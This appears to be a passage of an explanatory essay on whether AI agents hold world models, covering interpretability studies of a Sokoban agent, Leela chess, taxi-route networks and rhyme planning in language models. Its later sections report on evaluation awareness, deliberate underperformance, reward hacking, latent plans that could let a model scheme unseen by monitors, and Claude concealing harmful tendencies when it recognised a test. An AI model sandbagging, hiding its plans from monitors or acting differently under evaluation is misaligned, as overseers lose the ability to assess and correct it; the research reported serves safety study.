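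To test whether the paths guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed the activity for squares on the short route towards "never" and the activity at the start of the long route towards the direction it required. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent then solved the level by the long route:

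| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same edit, random vectors | Route of a box | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors of similar size diverted the agent about 30% of the time, so almost any disturbance of the short route has some effect. The clearest evidence comes from the layer 3 edits to a box's route, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

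*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. A probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the network's representation of a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when an edit counted as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. Editing the representation of the agent's own direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the looser criterion. On hard levels, the agent apparently relies on a plan for the boxes.

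They also found a likely reason why thinking time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan is unusually poor when it starts these circles. The probe for box directions scored 51% at that point, against 68% at comparable moments in other levels. The plan then improves faster than usual while the agent walks. Forcing the agent to stay idle for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned during training to stall until it has a better plan.

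### From plans to transitions

A plan such as "the next box on this square will go right" describes only what the agent is going to do, while a transition model also covers pushes that the agent considers and rejects. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them, whether or not it has an explicit model. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans is largely examples. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

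Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights that build the plan and found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's layers have 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 store parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

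In simplified form, the network builds a plan by working from both the box and the target. Consider a row of squares numbered 1 to 6, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5. The network gives square 2 a high "right" number because a box is there, and square 4 a high "right" number because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target. One set of weights copies high "right" numbers one square to the right, since a box pushed right from square 2 arrives on square 3 and could be pushed right again. Another set copies them one square to the left. Both sets give square 3 a high "right" number, which completes the path.

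If square 4 were a wall, the network would put a negative number there. The weights that copy to the left would carry it back to squares 3 and 2, weakening the path until a different direction could become the strongest. When two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other and only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. Removing the connections between the two directions kept both routes active. This weakens the case that the network considers only one plan at a time.

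The copying weights contain information about dynamics because they connect a push in a given direction with the square where the box would end up. The negative numbers encode the rule that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found "some components of a transition model", which is a fair description. These components apply to every arrangement of boxes and targets, so they serve many goals. The researchers found similar components in four other networks that they trained independently.

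The evidence that the agent uses these components is good but incomplete. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level, because longer paths remained stable. But this edit strengthened the existing rule without changing what it predicts. A better test of matching would be to rewrite the weights for a game in which each push moves a box two squares, and check whether the agent's plans suit that game.

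The network's comparison of routes is also crude. It chooses shorter paths mainly because they connect a target to a box sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The network does something close to planning as defined here, using partial rules for how boxes move rather than predictions of whole boards.

The network's design makes such rules easier to learn. Its internal activity has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so it doesn't have to discover that a push works the same way everywhere. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in agents with other designs and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

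### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied a larger example, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a tree search. They used only the network that suggests moves, which has 109 million parameters and suggests a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. This network learned to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so it is not a pure case of training without a model. Being trained to imitate a planner does not establish whether the network itself plans.

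Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker network doesn't. The player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. To find out where Leela stores important information, they altered a detail of the position, such as the location of one piece. They then copied Leela's activity for a single square from the altered position into a run on the original.

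Replacing the activity in a middle layer at the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares without an obvious role, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

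Some parts of Leela's network have connections that follow the movements of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the "rook" parts could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the flow of information through the parts for the piece making the third move sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, which is the closest result to a test of dynamics.

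Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers alternatives. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move of a line, although the probe for the seventh was only weakly accurate and the results varied greatly with the type of position. A full model of what follows a chess move would also have to include the opponent's reply. Cruz could partly decode these replies with probes, but disrupting their squares had no significant direct effect unless the player also used the same squares.

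The network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which some earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as it does when Leela succeeds.

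About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favour safe positions, so Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from that preference, which recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Leela also has an output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. An observer who saw only the chosen moves would wrongly conclude that the network had missed the sacrifice.

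### The two-step task

An agent can also behave as if it has a model when it doesn't. To tell model-based from model-free choices, psychologists often use a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a simplified version, the player picks A or B. A leads to a red room 70% of the time and a blue room 30%, and B does the reverse. Each room gives a reward with a probability that changes over time.

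Suppose the player picks A, happens to end up in the blue room and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner gives the credit to A and tends to pick it again. A planner gives the credit to the blue room and tends to switch to B, which usually leads there. The table shows which choice each favours after picking A, if only the latest result counts:

| Result of picking A | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
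|---|---|---|
| Red room, reward | A | A |
| Red room, no reward | B | B |
| Blue room, reward | A | B |
| Blue room, no reward | B | A |

People's choices typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can produce the planner's pattern. One such strategy treats the previous result as a cue for the next choice. Suppose the better room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap only rarely. If the player's previous choice was random and led to a reward in the red room, the red room is the better one with probability 0.8. Picking A next then earns a reward with probability

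$$0.7 \times 0.68 + 0.3 \times 0.32 = 0.572,$$

where 0.68 and 0.32 are the chances of a reward in the red and blue rooms, given what happened last time. Picking B earns a reward with probability 0.428. A learner that merely counts how often each choice paid off after each result will discover the difference. It ends up with a table of four entries that matches the planner's column, although it never estimates where A or B leads.

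A more sophisticated simulated learner uses many past results to infer which room is currently better, and has a fixed habit for each answer. The only part of the environment it models is the rewards. The effects of its first choice are built into its habits.

Changing the transitions would help to expose these strategies. Suppose the experimenter swaps the destinations of A and B and shows the player where each now leads. A planner could adapt its next choice. The learner with four entries would keep picking A after a reward in the red room, and would be rewarded only 42.8% of the time until it relearned the table.

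The same doubt applies to a well-known result about artificial networks. Jane Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on many episodes of related tasks. They then fixed its weights, so that it could adapt to a new episode only through changes in its internal activity. On the two-step task, its choices followed the planner's pattern. This shows that the procedure a network learns can differ from the procedure that trained it. But the network might have learned to infer which room is better and follow a habit for each case. If A usually leads to the red room throughout training, the network need not predict this when it chooses.

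### Taxi routes without a coherent map

The Manhattan network in which Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained several such networks on routes between the start and end points of real taxi journeys, some on the shortest routes and others on random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks produced were legal.

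Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks tracked a route's current position. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should have the same legal continuations, but the networks often treated such routes differently. The street maps the researchers reconstructed from the routes were incoherent, with impossible street orientations and nonexistent flyovers.

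They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A 40-turn route has a 33% chance of at least one replacement, so a drop of this size is consistent with most detours ruining the route. The share fell much less for the network trained on random walks, whose training data included many inefficient routes.

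None of this contradicts the recovery theorem, which assumes success at reaching goals, not just a high rate of legal turns. Even if 99.9% of turns are legal, about one in ten 100-turn routes will contain an illegal turn. The theorem also requires success at goals with several steps and choices between alternatives, whereas these networks accept only a single destination.

For a street map, the theorem would guarantee exact recovery. Each legal turn always leads to the same intersection, so $P(1-P)$ and the error bound are zero for every transition. If an agent had some guaranteed level of success at all the required goals, its choices would therefore determine the whole map. A network whose choices leave the map undetermined can't have such a guarantee, but it could still contain a good map, as Beckmann and colleagues found.

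In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested what a trained network assumes when it learns something new. They gave it a small amount of data from a new task whose answers depend on the state of the world it is supposed to have modelled, and examined how it generalised. In one experiment, a network had learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems.

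When networks trained on Othello learned new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat two boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both, even if the discs were different. Like a value-equivalent model, such a network favours the distinctions that its training required. This is evidence that the network's knowledge of the board doesn't automatically carry over to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that the network lacks a representation of the board, because a network can store information that it doesn't use when it learns from a few examples, and probes and edits had already found such a representation in a network trained on the same game.

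### Which claims the studies support

The table gives the most that each case supports. "Untested" means that the evidence described here doesn't address the claim.

| Case | Recoverable | Decodable | Represented | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Untested, and outside the theorem | Future moves from activity, rules for pushes from weights | Plans and partial transition rules | Plans, and probably the partial rules |
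| Leela's network | Untested, and outside the theorem | The player's future moves | Future moves and some of their consequences | Yes on many hard puzzles, though later layers can override the result |
| Two-step learner with four entries | Which choice usually leads to which room | Only by reading the whole table | No transition model | No |
| Wang's recurrent network | Which choice usually leads to which room | Untested | Not settled by its choices | Not settled by its choices |
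| Taxi network trained on random walks | An incoherent map | An accurate map, as Beckmann and colleagues found | Intersections and their connections | Yes for legal turns, but not shown for comparing routes |

In the two-step task, an outsider can recover where the choices lead only by assuming that the player chooses well. On that assumption, if the player tends to pick A after a reward in the red room, the outsider can infer that A leads there more often than B does. The outsider can't tell whether A leads there 70% or 90% of the time, because A is the better choice in both cases.

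## Which sense matters for interpretability and safety

Someone who has to decide whether to trust an agent rarely needs all four claims about its world model to be true. It depends on what they want to conclude. The table shows which claims some common conclusions need, with a blank where the conclusion doesn't depend on that claim:

| Conclusion | Recoverable | Decodable | Represented | Consulted |
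|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator extracted from the agent can check its plans | Needed | | | |
| An environment that is hard to learn limits the agent | Needed | | | |
| The agent will act in a certain way after the environment changes | | | | Needed |
| The agent foresaw a harm | | | Needed | |
| The agent intended the harm, or intended to deceive | | | Needed | Needed |
| The agent is planning at this moment | | Needed | | Needed |
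| An edit has changed or removed what the agent knows | | | | Needed |

### Checking plans with an extracted simulator

To check a plan, one has to predict what the world will do, and any accurate model is enough for that. Suppose a robot may push the sticky door up to ten times, and a safety rule requires its chance of being shut out to be below 1 in 100,000. If each push opens the door with probability 0.7, the chance that all ten fail is $0.3^{10}$, or about 0.000006. An outsider who has recovered only a range for that probability, 0.686 to 0.707, can assume the lowest value and get about 0.0000093, which still satisfies the rule. Because the check is about the door, it doesn't matter whether the range was recovered from the Table or the Calculator.

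David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed checks of this kind for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification of what the system must and must not do, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, which someone has to supply. The model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still lists such models as a research topic and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

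Richens and colleagues suggest recovering the world model from the agent. They expect model-free agents to become capable in environments that people can't yet model, which would leave a verifier without an accurate model. The recovered model would improve as the agent got better at long-term goals. They think problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, also become important as agents get better at these goals.

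### Rare events

Safety rules often concern events much rarer than a door that sticks. Suppose each push has a probability of 0.001 of breaking the hinge, which someone then repairs. For an agent with a failure rate of zero on goals up to depth 101, the theorem's error bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.001\times 0.999}{100}} \approx 0.0045,$$

or over four times the probability itself. To bring the error down to 0.0001, the agent would have to be competent at goals with a depth of nearly 200,000.

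A goal of depth 101 allows 50 pushes. The hinge survives all 50 with probability 0.951, so the agent picks "no breakages" over "at least one". But it would make the same choice for any breaking probability up to about 0.0138, and the procedure's estimate is zero. A verifier that used this estimate would certify that a plan with 1,000 pushes never breaks the hinge, although the true chance of at least one breakage is 63%. A more cautious verifier could assume 0.0138, but it would reject many safe plans.

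Once the outsider knows roughly how often the door opens, they can better estimate the breaking probability by offering the agent a different choice, between breaking the hinge with a single push and opening the door many times in a row. The probability of nineteen openings in a row is 0.00114, and that of twenty is 0.0008. The agent would therefore prefer nineteen openings to the breakage, but the breakage to twenty openings. Even allowing for the uncertainty about the door, the outsider can infer from these two choices that the breaking probability is between 0.0005 and 0.0014, using goals no deeper than 41. However, the agent has to choose well between goals that it would fail about 999 times in 1,000. Confirming this by experiment would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and few developers would have a reason to train an agent on such goals.

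### Obstacles with real agents

If a broken hinge stays broken, the environment is no longer communicating and the theorem doesn't apply. This gap is serious because the accidents that matter most, such as deaths, are irreversible.

To find out how often a push breaks the hinge, the outsider also has to give the agent the goal of breaking it. The agent doesn't have to achieve this goal, since the procedure uses only its first action. But an agent trained to refuse harmful goals would refuse these, and the outsider would learn nothing about the transitions a verifier cares about most.

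The procedure uses goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal notation. Richens and colleagues cite several agents built to accept such goals and suggest trying the procedure on them, partly to debug their behaviour, though most agents don't accept arbitrary formulas. Writing the formulas also requires a list of the environment's states. Extraction is supposed to help most where an agent understands its environment better than people do, but people may be unable to list the states of such an environment.

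The number of questions grows quickly too. An environment made up of twenty on-off switches has more than a million states. With a million states, ten actions and ten possible outcomes of each action, there are 100 million transition probabilities to recover. At 50 questions each, that takes 5 billion questions, or about 600 million if the outsider finds each switching number by repeatedly halving the range.

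If an agent behaves differently when someone tests it, a model recovered from those tests describes its test behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The effect on behaviour is less clear, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such remarks made little difference to what models did.

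For now, extraction looks most useful in small environments where accidents are reversible and engineers can already list the states, such as a warehouse with one robot. Engineers could compare the recovered probabilities with measured ones to look for mistakes.

### Limits on what an agent can learn

These obstacles don't affect the argument that a hard environment limits an agent's competence, because it holds even if nobody extracts the world model. If a competent policy determines the dynamics to within some error, no training process can reliably produce that policy from data that leave the dynamics more uncertain than that.

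Watching 50 pushes of the sticky door gives an estimate of its opening probability with a standard error of 0.065. A policy with a failure rate of zero on goals up to depth 2,001 determines the probability to within about 0.014. An agent that knew nothing about the door except those 50 pushes could have such a policy only by luck. It would need roughly 1,000 pushes to get one reliably. Richens and colleagues conclude that where the dynamics are too hard to learn, no one can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long-term goals. The agent will have to keep learning as it acts, no faster than the environment allows.

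The limit applies to agents that are competent at every goal in a large set. An agent can do well at a few goals with much less knowledge, as the machines that react without an obvious model do. The limit is therefore not very reassuring, because an agent could be dangerous while being good at only a few things.

### Change, foresight and intention

Suppose someone oils the sticky door, and the robots that use it have sensors that measure how often it opens. A robot with the Calculator could replace its stored 0.7 with the new figure, but a robot with the Table stores no such number. To predict which robot will adapt, an engineer has to know which stored items each one uses and whether the sensor can change them. Li and colleagues observe that heated debates about world models are often about whether good performance will carry over to new conditions, and give this as a reason to look at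 how a system works.

Claims about foresight depend even more on what happens inside the agent. Suppose a robot controlled by the Table pushes the door open and hits someone standing behind it. An outsider could have calculated from the robot's earlier choices that a push would probably open the door and hit anyone behind it. But no part of the robot contained that prediction, so the robot did not foresee the accident. The calculation is better evidence that the robot's designers were negligent, since they could have done it themselves.

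If the robot represented the likely collision before it pushed, it foresaw the harm, but it may not have intended it. An engineer could test for intent by setting the predicted chance of a collision to zero and changing nothing else. If the robot still pushes, the collision was probably a side effect that it ignored. If it no longer pushes, the collision was part of its reason for pushing. Similarly, an agent deceives someone when it chooses a message because it predicts that the message will give them a false belief, so an accusation of deception needs evidence that the agent made this prediction and that it affected the choice.

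### Planning inside language models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring it. A monitor would have to read the plan from the model's internal activity as the plan forms. A world model recovered from thousands of the agent's past choices wouldn't show what the agent is planning now.

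Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a language model plans ahead. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could choose its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme beforehand and write towards it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses beforehand. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises their evidence. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and at the line break, before the model began the second line, its activity included features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the predicted final word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding the feature for a word the researchers had chosen made the model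 end its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a way to find an internal direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. The direction shows how a change in the model's activity affects, on average over many texts, its chance of saying that word now or later. In a couplet whose first line ended in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 was going to write "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the model wrote "morning light". Changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". A model that improvised its rhymes would have chosen that earlier word without regard to the rhyme.

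Hanna and Ameisen make this kind of backward influence part of their definition of planning. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to plan. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had chosen the wrong article. When writing couplets, though, even the large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead.

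Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the output to the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of completions, although that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A monitor that relied on the probe would report a plan at the line break in all three models.

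Jacopin looked for planning at the line break in four smaller open models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and didn't find it. Replacing all of the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He doesn't think this refutes the result for Claude, because his models were far smaller and he had to find their features by a different method. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line as the first stage of planning.

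So some language models use plans for their own future words. As with the Sokoban and chess agents, a plan is not a world model in the strict sense. The effect of writing a word is trivial to predict, since the new text is just the old text plus that word. Predicting how a reader would respond to the text would be closer to having a world model, but the rhyming experiments don't test whether the model does this. They also don't show that the model predicts how several possible lines would turn out and picks the best.

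### Editing and removing knowledge

An engineer who wants to change what a model knows has to find every representation of that knowledge the model uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how easily one can miss some. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was readable from Claude's internal activity in all these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on that direction.

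People may try to make a model safer by editing it to remove dangerous knowledge. If they test the edit by asking the model questions, they might conclude that the knowledge is gone, while the model could still use it in tasks that don't rely on the edited part.

The same research found edits that carried over to several tasks. Exchanging "France" for "China" could change a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, these exchanges produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edits. An engineer would need much better results before relying on an edit for safety.

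### Whether recoverability is the safer standard

There is a good case for preferring claims about recoverability wherever they are enough. They don't depend on a theory of representation, which philosophers still dispute, or on intervention tests, which can mislead. Richens and colleagues add that their procedure works even when a company keeps its model's weights private. The procedure also applies to every agent that meets the theorem's conditions, whereas researchers may have to retrain a probe whenever the agent or its environment changes.

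The case against starts from the assumption that the agent is competent, which requires the outsider to trust its choices on many goals that nobody has tested. Its correct answers so far are a good guide to the rest only if all the answers have a common source, as the Calculator's do. An outsider who doesn't know how the agent was made needs some idea of how it works to decide which answers to trust, so recoverability doesn't remove the need for a theory of the agent's internals as completely as it seems to.

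Recoverability is also a poor standard for detecting abilities that an agent doesn't show. An agent that deliberately performs badly has a high failure rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it, and an outsider could mistake its choices for ignorance. Looking inside the agent can help. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude's internal activity sometimes included representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model could show harmful tendencies that it had concealed in its ordinary answers.
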